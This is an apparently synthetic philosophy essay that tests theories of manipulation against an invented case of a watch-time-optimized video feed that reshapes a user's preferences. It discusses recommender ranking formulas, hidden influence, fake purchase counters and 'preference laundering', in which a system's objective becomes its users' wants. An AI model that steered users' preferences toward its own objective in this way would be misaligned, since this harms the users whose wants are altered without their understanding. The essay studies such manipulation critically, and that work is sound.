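# Manipulation theories as a test of preferences shaped by optimizing systems

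## How optimizing systems produce preferences, and what a test of them must decide

In moral philosophy, manipulation is influence on what people believe, want or do that differs from both giving them good reasons and forcing them. Until recently, philosophers discussed it mostly as part of other topics, such as advertising and medical ethics, where it may invalidate a patient's consent. Worries about online technology have driven much of the newer work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018).

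Engineers build many social media feeds, advertising systems and chatbots to raise a score, such as minutes watched, purchases or positive ratings. An optimizing system is one whose outputs come from training, search or selection that favours whatever raises the score, which is called its objective. People who use such systems can come to want things they did not want before. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI designers should stop treating human preferences as fixed, and they give the example of a casual listener whom YouTube's recommendations turn into an obsessed fan over a single weekend. Should the platform, a friend, or a researcher measuring user satisfaction take the fan's new wants at face value? A theory of manipulation looks like a natural tool for answering this, since it ought to separate acceptable from unacceptable influence.

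### Preferences and the ways of changing them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y". Someone can prefer tea to coffee without believing that tea is better for everyone, and her preference is distinct from the act of ordering tea. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states, but economists have largely not gone that far.

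The gap between choice and preference matters for feeds because they mostly record behaviour. In *Recommended Selves*, a paper on recommendation algorithms and authenticity, Brown (2026) imagines a user who stops scrolling and stays on a video for twelve seconds. He may have enjoyed it and want more. It may have caught his eye even though he thinks such videos are a waste of time. He may have hated it and watched anyway, or his spouse may have started talking to him. The feed records the same behaviour in each case. People also hold different kinds of preference at once. Kanwal and Tran distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. For example, a person can want another clip now and also be committed to going to bed at eleven.

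An induced preference is one that a person has partly because someone or something else influenced them. The term implies no criticism. A love of chess that a girl picked up from her grandmother is an induced preference, and so is a craving for cigarettes that began with an advertisement.

Rational persuasion produces preferences by giving people reasons to assess. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) states that it succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's own scrutiny. Coercion changes the person's options instead. A robber's victim may reason well when she hands over her wallet, because the robber has made keeping it too dangerous. According to the philosopher Joseph Raz, manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and perverts the way she reaches decisions or forms preferences.

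Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, who wrote an early account of manipulation, give a medical example of the middle ground between persuasion and force. A doctor wants a patient to take a drug. She could convince him that he needs it, or force him. She could also make clear that she will be upset if he refuses, so that he gives in to stay on good terms with her even though he is unconvinced. Other everyday examples are guilt trips, nagging, exaggeration and deliberately stoking a fear.

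Defining manipulation as any influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion would cover far too much. A candidate who wears a suit to an interview hopes to make an impression, and the suit gives the interviewer hardly any rational basis for judging what the candidate is like on an ordinary day, but few people would call that manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that experts commonly define manipulation as pursuing a goal by influencing people who are not fully aware of what is happening or do not fully understand it, but it also notes disagreement about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. The main philosophical accounts considered below variously hold that influence is manipulative because it bypasses reasoning or stays hidden, because it tricks people into mistakes, or because the manipulator does not care whether it reveals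 any reasons.

### Three questions that the word runs together

Someone who says that a feed manipulates its users may be making any of three claims. The first is that the feed's influence belongs in the same category as guilt trips and gaslighting, unlike a good argument. The second is a moral complaint about that influence. The third is that others need not defer to the users' new preferences. For this third claim, a legitimate preference is one that others should treat as the person's own when they serve, measure or respect what she wants.

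Classifying an influence as manipulation is fairly easy to separate from objecting to it. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, discuss whether manipulation is wrong by definition and report two reasons for doubt, both from the philosopher Allen Wood. The first is that people might well applaud a politician who silences a heckler by skilful manipulation when he could have had security drag the man out. The second is that "it can be manipulative" sounds like an informative answer to the question of what is wrong with social media, but would add little if "manipulative" meant "wrongly influential". In a harsher case, an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where the bomb is. Many philosophers would say that the interrogator does manipulate, and that saving the city outweighs whatever is wrong with it.

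Whether someone has a complaint about how her preference was formed is also a separate question from whether the preference should count. Suppose a teacher manipulates a student into taking a geology class and the student, after a year of fieldwork, loves geology. She may still have a grievance against the teacher, but it would be strange for a careers adviser to tell her that her love of the subject does not count. Now suppose a customer wants a supplement because a friend sincerely recommended it, relying on a study he did not know was fraudulent. The friend has manipulated nobody and may have done nothing wrong, yet a pharmacist who knows about the fraud has good reason not to treat the customer's wish for the supplement as settling what she wants.

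Anyone who moves from "this influence was manipulative" to "this preference should not count" needs a premise connecting the two. That premise may be true, but it needs an argument, which a definition of manipulation does not provide.

Whether a preference has standing matters in practice to people who build AI systems from human feedback. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks which preferences a system should follow when people's moral judgments shift over time. It argues that designers should account for "legitimate" changes and might ignore "illegitimate" ones, and that telling them apart requires knowing the mechanism behind the change. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a related worry called "preference laundering," in which a system's own objective becomes part of what its users want through long interaction. A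 company whose system did this could truthfully report that it gives people what they ask for. A satisfaction survey would not reveal the problem, because the answers would come from the altered preferences.

### Why an outside cause cannot settle it

One could test a preference by its origin, without using a theory of manipulation. The preference would count only if it arose within the person rather than being put there by something outside. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith made roughly this argument in *The Affluent Society* (1958). Econlib quotes him as saying that an individual's wants can be urgent only if they are "original with himself", and that "one cannot defend production as satisfying wants if that production creates the wants".

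Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, accepted that most wants originate outside the person but rejected the conclusion that this makes them unimportant. Our innate wants, he wrote, probably stop at food, shelter and sex, and we learn the rest by living among people who enjoy various things. Nobody wanted novels before novels existed. His own taste for Jane Austen did not originate with him, and schools deliberately try to create such tastes in children, even employing producers of literature to do it. If an outside origin made a want unimportant, he argued, all literature, music and painting would be unimportant.

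The evidence that Kanwal and Tran collect makes the origin test look even worse. Preferences form through other people's example, through tools that make some actions easier than others, and through a person's own earlier choices. They also depend on how a question is worded. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, although the two figures carry the same information. A test that rejected every preference with outside causes would leave almost none to respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that everything we do responds to circumstances we do not control, so a theory has to distinguish the influences that undermine self-government from those that merely feed into it. Philosophers agree that brainwashing and addiction undermine self-government, but they disagree about why.

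Hayek conceded that if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers will want, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity". He thought no producer could, because each competes with many others and because neighbours influence a consumer far more than any single seller does. A personalized feed weakens that reply somewhat, since one system selects what a particular person sees next, hour after hour, and adjusts the selection to her responses. Users can still close the app, and they still have neighbours, so "determine" remains too strong a word. Strong influence is also not obviously a fault. Parents come close to determining which food their children find comforting, yet people don't discount a taste for a mother's soup for that reason. How the influence works seems to be what matters, so a test has to examine how the feed operates.

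### How a feed chooses what to show

*How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) reconstructs the usual design from company posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. A recommender, the program that selects items for a feed, starts with everything it could display, possibly millions of items. In the moderation stage, automated filters remove or flag items in undesirable categories. Candidate generation cuts the remainder to about 500 items that might interest the user. Ranking gives each candidate a score and sorts the list by it. Re-ranking then adjusts the order to improve the overall mix; Instagram's Explore view, for example, penalizes successive posts by the same author. The user sees the items at the top.

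Most of the work happens in ranking. Machine-learning models, trained on records of past behaviour, predict how likely this user is to like, comment on or share each item, and how long she will spend on it (her "dwell time"). A formula combines the predictions into one value. Brown quotes a simplified version from Thorburn and colleagues:

Value = 1 · Pr(like) + 3 · Pr(comment) + 10 · Pr(share) + 4 · (expected dwell time) − 6 · Pr(fake account) − 7 · Pr(low-quality news) − 10 · Pr(clickbait)

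Pr(like) is the predicted probability that the user will like the item if the feed shows it to her, and the other terms work the same way. The multipliers reflect how much the platform values each behaviour. The last three terms are penalties for suspect content, which is why no real platform optimizes for engagement alone.

Take two invented items, X and Y, and set the penalties to zero.

| Term | Weight | Prediction for X | Adds to X | Prediction for Y | Adds to Y |
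|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Share | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Dwell time | 4 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.6 | 2.40 |
| Total | | | 2.26 | | 3.09 |

Y ranks above X, so if there is room for only one of them the feed shows Y, even though the user is twice as likely to press "like" on X. Dwell time supplies most of both totals and nearly half of Y's lead of 0.83. The penalties would put X first if the platform's classifier gave Y a more than 8.3 per cent chance of being clickbait and X a zero chance. But no term measures whether the user has any reason to watch, so reasons affect the total only through the behaviour they are likely to produce. A superb lecture can score well if the models predict that she will stay for it, and so can a video that makes her angry enough to comment.

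Platforms set the weights in different ways. According to Thorburn and colleagues, YouTube prioritizes watch time, and TikTok prioritizes retention and time spent in the app. Some companies let an algorithm choose the weights that best raise one overriding measure, such as retention. The basic structure of weighting predictions and adding them up remains in use. According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, the code that X published for its For You feed does this with predictions from a model based on xAI's Grok. The model predicts actions that signal approval, such as replies and shares, and actions that signal the opposite, such as blocking and muting.

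A ranking formula can shape preferences only because tastes change, partly in response to what people do. Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. A user with no settled view about cooking videos may watch one because it was at the top, and may like the genre slightly better afterwards. The system records her viewing, raises its predictions for similar videos, and includes more of them in its next selection. This loop can run even if the system gains nothing from the change in her taste. Whether the system does gain is a separate question that is harder to answer.

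### Mira's feed

In an invented case, Mira uses a video feed whose only objective is watch time, so every weight in the formula above is zero except the one on dwell time. Nobody at the company has plans for Mira in particular. The system ranks videos by how long it predicts she will watch and updates its predictions as she watches. After three months she has a new preference, and there are three versions of how she got it.

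In the learning variant, the feed starts showing her recordings of gamelan, the Indonesian percussion music, because people with similar histories watched them to the end. The recordings are good. At first she hears a pleasant blur, but after some weeks she can follow the interlocking parts and notice when a player does something clever with them. She now prefers this music to the pop she used to put on, and the performances really have the qualities she enjoys.

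In the habit variant, Mira's feed fills up with very short clips that play automatically, one after another. Most are dull, but a very funny one turns up at intervals she cannot predict. She comes to crave the clips and reaches for her phone whenever there is a pause in the day, though she would rate most of them two stars out of five. She has no false beliefs about the clips. She can see that autoplay is on, but she has never thought about the spacing of the good ones.

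In the false-signal variant, Mira sees videos about a backpack with a counter showing how many people have bought one. The number is hugely inflated because it includes automated accounts. The company's testing software tried several counters and kept this one because viewers stay longer when the number is high. Mira reasons, sensibly given the number she sees, that a bag so many people have chosen is probably good. She now wants the backpack more than the one she was going to buy.

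All three preferences have outside causes and trace back to the same objective, but they do not seem to deserve the same treatment. A friend choosing a birthday present for Mira could buy gamelan tickets without hesitation. He would probably tell her about the fake counter before buying the backpack. The clips are a harder case, because Mira really does crave them but thinks little of them herself.

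Each account of manipulation has to cover all three variants. This is what philosophers call the method of cases, in which they propose conditions for a concept and check them against examples. Jongepier and Klenk warn that the method may rely on the intuitions of a rather narrow group of people, and that manipulation may have no set of necessary and sufficient conditions, only a family resemblance among clear examples. Mira's case requires something a little different from a definition, because an account could classify every guilt trip correctly and still be no help to the friend with the birthday present.

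## Manipulation as bypassing reason or hiding the influence

Mira came to like gamelan by listening closely, but her craving for short clips grew with very little thought. Philosophers often say that manipulation "bypasses" a person's reason, so perhaps a preference deserves less respect when the influence behind it bypassed her reasoning. This test depends on what "bypass" means, and the word has at least four readings.

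### Four readings of "bypass", from strict to loose

On the strictest reading, an influence bypasses reason when it produces behaviour without any input from deliberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a subliminal message, "Drink Coke", that works on people without their weighing the matter, but it warns that popular accounts wildly exaggerate what subliminal advertising, hypnosis and conditioning can do. Philosophers have invented purer cases. In one by Alfred Mele, retold in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin 2014), a dean who thinks a professor should work harder hires psychologists to brainwash her into it. If manipulation had to work this way, there would be almost none of it, because someone who gives in to a guilt trip or to gaslighting still deliberates, only badly. Even Mira, who sometimes picks up her phone without deciding to,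 can notice what she is doing and put it down.

Eric Cave's reading is a little looser. He separates a person's "concerns", which are what she consciously favours, from her unconscious motives, and he calls influence through the latter "motive manipulation". In his example, a man who has grudgingly agreed to see a play triggers his companion's unconscious compulsion to check the stove. She turns back, and they miss the opening, as he hoped. Cave also counts crude behavioural conditioning, and building up a craving through irregular rewards looks like a mild form of that, so his account covers Mira's clips fairly well. It does not cover the backpack, because she is conscious of wanting a good bag. Cave does not claim that all manipulation works through unconscious motives.

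Other writers ask only whether the person is aware of the influence. For the political theorist Alan Ware, the target of manipulation does not know, or does not understand, how someone else is affecting her choices. Alan Strudler gives a narrower condition, that a chain of events changes what a person does only because she is unaware of it. He thinks this is sufficient for manipulation but not necessary. The fake purchase counter meets Strudler's condition, since it helps sell backpacks only while people believe the number. The clips may not meet it, because Mira might crave them just as much after learning how the feed spaces out the good ones.

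The loosest reading is Raz's, on which manipulation perverts a person's decision-making. The person still deliberates, but something non-rational affects the deliberation, such as the wording of a survival rate. Every feed exerts some influence of this kind, because some video has to come first. Defenders of "nudges", which steer people by arranging their options without forbidding any, have made a similar point about cafeterias. Something has to go at eye level, so they see no reason to call choosing it manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia responds that passengers in a crowded subway car cannot help bumping into one another, but it would still be wrong for a man on his way to a job interview to deliberately push a rival candidate out of the door.

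### Hidden influence and the authorship of decisions

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the most influential version of the awareness reading. It defines manipulation as hidden influence, meaning that the target is not consciously aware of it and could not easily become aware of it if she tried to understand what was affecting her decision. Their longer article, *Online Manipulation: Hidden Influences in a Digital World* (2019), uses the example of a car dealership manager who wants her staff to stay late. She can point out that summer shoppers come in the evening and that staying would earn the staff more commission, offer overtime pay, or threaten to fire people. In each case the staff understand what she is doing and still make the decision themselves, even under the threat. If she has no authority to fire anyone, however, the threat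 is manipulation, because the staff are mistaken about how she is influencing them.

On this account, manipulation depends on whether people are aware of an influence, not on whether they respond to it rationally. Someone can be manipulated while reasoning perfectly well from a planted falsehood, and someone who responds irrationally to an influence they can see has not been manipulated. Susser and colleagues treat hiddenness as the only necessary condition. Manipulators usually impose a hidden influence by exploiting vulnerabilities, which include cognitive biases, emotions, lack of information, and weaknesses that come from a person's history or social position. Targeting, which fits the influence to a particular person's weaknesses, makes the manipulation worse.

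Theories that define manipulation as hidden influence also require that somebody intend to hide it. People know that causes they cannot see shape their experience, and they still feel that their decisions are their own. They do not expect somebody to be meddling deliberately and in secret, as happens in the film *The Truman Show* to a man who does not know that his whole life is a television programme.

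On this account, hidden influence matters because it can undermine autonomy, the capacity to make one's own choices. Autonomy has two parts. Competence is the ability to deliberate and act on the result, and authenticity is the ability to reflect on one's values and goals and endorse them as one's own. Nobody shapes her life entirely alone, but a woman who knows that someone is trying to sway her can weigh that fact along with everything else, so her decision is still partly her own. If she doesn't know, she acts on another person's reasons while taking them for her own.

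In one example, a man who loves martinis but ought not to drink has friends who parade the finest ones in front of him. He sees what they are doing, so if he drinks, the decision is still his. In another, his friends know that he worries about his weight, and they post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them. He stays sober, as he agrees he should, without realizing that they are influencing him. Susser and colleagues hold that the second group manipulated him, even if he would have stayed sober anyway, because the harm lies in how he came to decide.

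That is a reasonable view of what the friends did. But the man endorses his wish to stay sober, much as the student manipulated into taking a geology class came to love the subject. A host would be wrong to pour the man a martini on the ground that the wish was not really his.

### The three questions applied to Mira

The account raises three questions: whether Mira was aware of the influence, whether she could easily have become aware of it, and whether it exploited a weakness. The account also requires that the influence be hidden intentionally. Nobody at the company has plans for Mira, so under this requirement the feed might not count as manipulative in any of the three variants. But philosophers dispute whether manipulation requires intent, so the three questions are worth applying without that requirement.

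| | Gamelan | Clips | Backpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was she aware of the influence? | She knew that the feed picked the videos | She saw the autoplay but never noticed the spacing | She saw the counter but thought it counted people |
| Could she easily have become aware? | In outline, yes | In outline, yes; the spacing would be hard to spot | No |
| Did it exploit a weakness? | At most, the habit of watching what comes first | Yes, the pull of unpredictable rewards | Yes, her lack of any means to check the number |
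| Result | Probably not manipulation | Depends on how much she has to know | Manipulation |

The backpack gives the clearest result, because Susser and colleagues class deception as a kind of manipulation and list among the manipulator's tools the suggestion that many others have already made the same choice. Even an accurate counter might be manipulative. The state of Minnesota truthfully told its residents that 90 per cent of them paid their taxes, hoping to get the rest to pay. The longer article calls this tactic plausibly manipulative because its purpose may have been hidden.

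Susser and colleagues' discussion of the ride-hailing company Uber helps in judging the clips. Uber queued up a driver's next ride before the current one had ended, which made it harder to stop working. It also sent drivers who were about to log off messages such as "you're $10 away from making $330!", which play on people's attachment to goals, even arbitrary ones. Susser and colleagues conclude that the messages were not manipulative and that the queuing was not obviously so, because drivers could see what was happening. They do consider Uber's maps manipulative, because the maps mixed current demand with predicted demand and so misled drivers about where they could earn money. Mira's autoplay resembles the queuing. The spacing of the funny clips is less visible than either, though it does not misinform her.

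Is her rough grasp of the feed enough, or would she also have to know about the spacing? The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised this difficulty for every hiddenness account. A government that puts graphic pictures on cigarette packets surely does not also have to explain the psychology of disgust. Susser and colleagues reply that people get by on reliable assumptions. Smokers can guess that health officials want to put them off smoking, and roughly how the pictures do it. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print the pictures so that smokers would turn to alcohol.

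This answer works well for cigarette packets, but it does not distinguish Mira's music from her clips. She assumes, correctly, that the feed shows her things she is likely to watch. If that is enough, the influence was open in both cases, but if she needs to know the details, it was hidden in both, because she knew no more about why gamelan appeared than about why the good clips were so far apart. Only the question about weakness distinguishes the two cases, and even that distinction is doubtful. Susser and colleagues consider it plausibly manipulative for a cafeteria to put healthy food at eye level, since this works outside awareness and uses a bias. A recording at the top of a feed benefits from much the same bias. Yet a diner who tries the carrots because they are in front of him, and finds after a month that he loves them, really does love them. The placement explains why he took the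 first bite but much less about why he still likes carrots, and the three questions are all about the placement.

### Open pressure, innocent influence and voters who reason

Some manipulation is done openly. A teenager who nags her father for a new phone hides neither her method nor her aim, and guilt trips and peer pressure are usually just as obvious. Susser and colleagues reply that such cases are not manipulation. If the target cannot resist the pressure, it is coercion, and if he can resist but gives in, he has acted on bad reasons. They also suspect that people who seem to manipulate openly have usually tried to hide what they were doing and failed. That may be true of many guilt trips, but it is hard to believe of nagging, which depends on being noticed.

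Radim Belohrad and Gregory Whitfield argue that manipulative influence can be open as long as the intention behind it is disguised or, for Whitfield, deniable. This fits Iago, who poses as Othello's friend while working to destroy him, but not the teenager, who has no hidden intention to deny.

These counterexamples probably weaken hiddenness more as a definition of manipulation than as a test of preferences. The father who buys the phone usually does so to stop the nagging, not because he has come to want it, and he would say so if asked. Guilt is a harder case for the test because it can leave a person with a lasting wish to make amends for something that was never her fault. She knows who made her feel guilty, so a test for hidden influence would accept the wish.

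Raz's reading has the opposite problem, since it counts too many influences as manipulation. A photograph of a diseased lung may tell a smoker nothing new, and it works on his feelings, yet few people object to it. The same goes for asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end of what he is about to do, and for wearing a suit to an interview. One could broaden "reason" to include fitting emotions, but then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, one has to say which emotional appeals are fitting, and that is close to the question the account was supposed to answer. The hiddenness account handles these cases better, because smokers understand why the photograph is there and interviewers know that applicants dress up.

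Gorin challenges the bypassing idea in a different way, with cases in which the manipulator needs the victim's reasoning. In one, Jones is running for president and cannot win without religious conservatives. He doubts that God exists, but he quotes Scripture at every rally. The voters infer that he is like them, which gives them an apparent reason to support him, so they vote for him. Quoting Scripture would not have helped him if they had been unable to draw that inference.

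One could reply that Jones subverts the voters' reasoning without bypassing it, and Gorin tests this reply with further cases. In one, a woman of ninety is determined to have an expensive treatment that her doctor thinks would be futile. He tells her, truthfully, that 10 per cent of patients die, rather than that 90 per cent survive, and she declines. This does look like subversion, since the wording kept her from acting on her own values. In another, someone plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months' time. He spends the interval giving you sensible advice and sound arguments to earn your trust, but has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. Gorin thinks he was manipulating you all along, although your reasoning worked properly and every reason he gave you was good.

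Someone who thinks manipulation must be hidden can accept all of these verdicts, because in each case the victim does not know what the other person intends. But the voters and the person who gets the good advice can see the speeches and arguments, and only the plan behind them is hidden. A feed that ranks by predicted watch time has no such plan, so the best reply to Gorin depends on a hidden plan that Mira's case lacks.

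Massimo Renzo (2025) keeps the idea that manipulation works against reason but drops the claim that it bypasses reason. On his view, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia, a manipulator intentionally exploits our capacity to respond to reasons so that we either fail to do what we have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. This fits Jones's voters, who respond to a reason he has faked. It also describes what is wrong in the backpack case better than bypassing does, because Mira's inference from the counter was sensible and the counter exploited that. The two months of honest advice are harder for Renzo's view to explain, because it is not obvious that the listener fell short in any way.

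The encyclopedia raises the concern that "reasons" can mean many things, which makes Renzo's view hard to apply until one knows which reasons are at stake. In another of Gorin's cases, Jacques believes that life would not be worth living if there were no God. His cousin James, who stands to inherit, presents him with the strongest arguments for atheism, and Jacques is persuaded and kills himself. Jacques responded to his reasons if they depend on his own beliefs, but he made a terrible mistake if they are the reasons there really are. The same ambiguity affects Mira's clips. Each clip really might be funny, which is some reason to watch the next, so she fails to respond to her reasons only if her two-star ratings, or her other plans for the evening, count for more.

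### Whether disclosure cures the preference

If the trouble with an influence is that it is hidden, disclosing it seems to be the remedy. Suppose the company tells Mira everything, including how it predicts watch time, how it spaces the good clips, and why irregular rewards are hard to give up, and she understands and believes it. For Susser and colleagues, an influence that a person knows about becomes an ordinary part of how she makes decisions. So if Mira keeps watching, she is like the man with the martinis, perhaps weak-willed but still making her own choice.

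Her craving might be just as strong as it was the day before. People who play slot machines generally know that the payouts are random, and many of them keep playing. *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* (Klenk, 2023) cites research which found that telling people an advertisement was personalized did not significantly change their decisions. That research tested only a label, and a full explanation might have more effect. Still, it is evidence against assuming that knowing about an influence frees people from it.

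The influence was hidden during the three months in which the craving formed, and an explanation in the fourth month cannot change that. The explanation comes too late if hidden origins discredit a preference, but it may completely answer the objection that Mira cannot now take account of the influence. Susser and colleagues wrote mainly about decisions, which a person makes at a particular moment, and their account does not say which objection applies to a want that lasts for months.

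Wang (2022), in *Transparency as Manipulation?*, argues that publishing how an algorithm works can itself be a means of manipulation. His main example is the FICO score, which, according to Klenk, more than 90 per cent of American lenders use to judge borrowers. The public can find out what kinds of data go into the score and that it rewards paying bills on time, so borrowers adjust their behaviour. Gradually, Wang argues, they come to see the scoring rules as natural and scientific, and they stop asking whether the system is arbitrary or unfair. Lenders get disciplined customers who rarely default. Similarly, a page explaining that the feed "learns what you love" from watch time might lead Mira to treat the hours she spends on clips as proof that she loves them.

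Klenk thinks Wang is right about the danger but cannot establish it with the theory he takes from Susser and colleagues. That theory requires manipulation to be hidden, and Wang is describing something open. Wang relies instead on the exploitation of vulnerabilities, but even under that theory this is not enough for manipulation, since a manager can exploit an employee's vulnerability with an open threat. Klenk also doubts that taking norms for granted is a vulnerability at all, because it is part of the general human habit of following norms. Finally, he argues that if the scoring system is unfair, it was unfair before anyone explained it, and an accurate explanation that fails to free borrowers leaves them no worse off.

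This last step seems too quick. An explanation that stops people from questioning a system could make it last longer, which would leave them worse off. Klenk replies that nobody has shown that this happens, and that unfair systems hardly need transparency to survive. The disagreement is partly empirical, and neither side has the relevant evidence.

Klenk's remedy is to look at why a company chose its way of being transparent. On this view, a company that makes explanatory videos because they help users understand is not manipulating them, but one that makes the videos to win favour is, because it did not choose them in order to reveal reasons. In a 2023 reply to a critic who asked why anyone should mind, Wang makes the related point that firms can use selective openness to soothe the public and regulators. He grants that nobody can reflect on every detail of daily life, but he thinks people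 need to be able to reflect when they want to, and that society as a whole has a duty to protect that ability.

Klenk's further objection to hiddenness is that if victims can undo manipulation by becoming sufficiently aware, efforts against it may go into educating them when they should go into restraining manipulators. A company could publish a thorough help page, change nothing else, and point out that any user who still craves the clips does so with full information.

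The effect of an explanation on Mira depends on whether she had been relying on the hidden fact. She wanted the backpack because of the number of buyers. If she learns that the number is false, the desire should fade, unless she has since found something else to like about the bag. If she learns why gamelan first appeared in her feed, she probably won't care, since how the music reached her was never why she liked it. The spacing of the clips was not among her reasons for wanting them either, so learning about it gives her nothing to correct. But unlike the music, the clips have little else to recommend them, and she knew that before anyone explained the feed to her.

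## Manipulation as trickery or induced mistakes

Mira wants the backpack because of a false number, and she craves clips that she herself rates at two stars. Trickery accounts of manipulation begin with faults like these. To deceive someone is to trick her into a false belief. On a trickery account, manipulation also includes tricking her into an unfitting emotion or a desire she has no good reason to have. These accounts are about the state of mind an influence produces, so they seem better suited than the hiddenness account to judging a preference that lasts for months.

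### Ideals for belief, desire and emotion

The philosopher Robert Noggle developed the best-known version. His *Manipulative Actions* (1996) opens with the observation that people who would never assault or steal from one another often manipulate one another. He pictures the manipulator as operating a machine whose levers are the victim's beliefs, desires and emotions. Werner's *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (2024) explains that each lever has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant to the situation, desires should conform to what the person believes she has reason to do, and emotions should draw her attention to what matters most. For Noggle, someone acts manipulatively if she tries to move another person's levers away from these settings.

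For Noggle, the direction in which an influence moves someone matters, whatever the means. Barnhill's *You’re Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper* quotes his example of a speaker who describes starving children in Rwanda vividly so that her listener will give their suffering its proper weight. She is working on his feelings, but Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling" because she is trying to improve his response. Noggle can say the same about showing a smoker a photograph of a diseased lung, a case that caused trouble for Raz's reading of "bypass".

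Barnhill compares two cases of guilt. In the first, Janice's father thinks her trip to Brazil is a waste of money, so he tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels guilty and cancels. In the second, Janice has embezzled money from her employer, and her father tells her all weekend that it was wrong, until she feels guilty and returns it. In both cases, she may see exactly what he is doing. Only the first case is manipulation, because there he makes her feel guiltier than he thinks she should. Unlike a test for hidden influence, Noggle's account can therefore fault a wish to make amends that grew out of unfounded guilt, even when the person knows who made her feel guilty.

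### When a desire falls short

A test of preferences depends mostly on the ideal for desires. Noggle mentions that a desire can fail to conform to what a person believes she has reason to do because psychological conditioning distorts it or weakness of will cancels it out. Conditioning is not a fault in itself. In Noggle's view, a psychologist who conditions a patient to want what the patient already believes he has reason to want is practising therapy.

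This ideal fits Mira's clips better than the bypassing accounts did. Irregular rewards built up the craving, and she does not believe she has much reason to satisfy it. She might grant that a funny clip is worth a minute of her time, but she wants to watch for two hours, so her desire is far stronger than her own opinion of the clips supports. By contrast, she wants to hear the gamelan roughly as much as she thinks it deserves.

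The backpack is a harder case because Mira's desire for it fits her beliefs perfectly, but her belief about the number of buyers is faulty. Her desire would pass a test that only compared it with her beliefs, so anyone applying Noggle's ideals to a preference also has to check the beliefs that support it.

Many harmless preferences don't rest on a belief about reasons. A man who finds his mother's soup comforting doesn't usually have a belief about why he should. If the ideal required a reason for every desire, it would discredit most of what people enjoy. It is better read as requiring only that a person's desires not conflict with their beliefs about their reasons.

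Even on that milder reading, one can remove a conflict by changing the beliefs rather than the desire. Suppose the feed also shows Mira videos about how busy people need to switch off, and she comes to believe that she needs two hours of clips at the end of the day. Her craving no longer conflicts with her beliefs. Whether it now meets the ideal depends on whether the new belief is true, which is much harder to check than a purchase counter. She cannot settle it by her own standards, because the feed has changed those too.

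### Disguised reasons and self-interest

Claudia Mills's version of the trickery view, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a manipulator offers someone "bad reasons, disguised as good", and knows that they are bad. The inflated counter is such a reason, but Mills's definition also requires someone who knows it is bad, and at Mira's company it was the testing software that kept the counter. The clips do not fit the definition because nobody offers Mira a reason to want them.

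Barnhill objects that Mills's definition leaves out manipulation that involves no reasons. For example, a homeowner bakes cookies before showing her house because she knows the smell will make buyers more inclined to bid, but she does not present the smell as an argument. Noggle's ideals cover this case, since a pleasant smell on the day of a visit is a poor basis for wanting a house. They also explain why a bakery that puts fresh cookies by an open window does not manipulate anyone, since the smell is a good basis for wanting a cookie.

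Barnhill thinks Noggle's account is nearly right but too broad. In one of her invented cases, an adviser tells President George W. Bush that decisions that look tough will get him re-elected, and Bush, who badly wants to be re-elected, decides to invade Iraq. By the adviser's own standards this is grossly excessive self-interest, so he has moved Bush away from an ideal, yet he only gave information and advice. Barnhill first considers requiring that manipulation lead a person to act against her own interests, but this would wrongly exclude a nurse who manipulates a stubborn heart patient for his own good by flirting with him until he takes his medicine.

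She concludes that the shortfall must typically harm the person's interests or be likely to harm them in the particular context. Giving in to flirtation is typically bad for people, even if it saves this patient's life, while ambition typically serves the ambitious person, even when it is bad for everyone else. Her draft also required the influence to be intentional and measured the shortfall by the manipulator's ideals. The definition from the published 2014 chapter, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, includes neither requirement, so it is easier to apply to software. Without intent, the definition needs another way to exclude accidents, such as a condition that the influence occurs partly because it tends to produce such a shortfall.

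The self-interest clause probably improves the definition, but it is less useful in a test of preferences. Suppose a man watches videos about wealth until he cares about money far more than before, then works harder and gets rich. Under Barnhill's clause, the videos may not count as manipulation. But a friend asking whether he really wants money would reach the same answer without the clause. People also have wants that are bad for them and still entirely their own, such as the martini lover's wish for another drink.

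### Whose ideals count

People disagree about how guilty, angry or ambitious someone should be, so Noggle needs to say whose ideals determine the proper setting of the levers. He chooses the influencer's ideals and draws a parallel with lying, since whether someone lies depends on what she herself believes to be true. He doubts that there are objective ideals for emotions, because reasonable people often disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or mere annoyance. He also rejects the target's own ideals as the standard, because an influencer often does not know what they are and so could never be sure whether she was manipulating anyone.

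He accepts some awkward consequences. On his view, a racist who stirs up another person's fear of some group does not manipulate that person if he sincerely believes the person ought to feel it, however culpable the belief. Children who sulk because they sincerely think they are entitled to attention do not manipulate their parents either.

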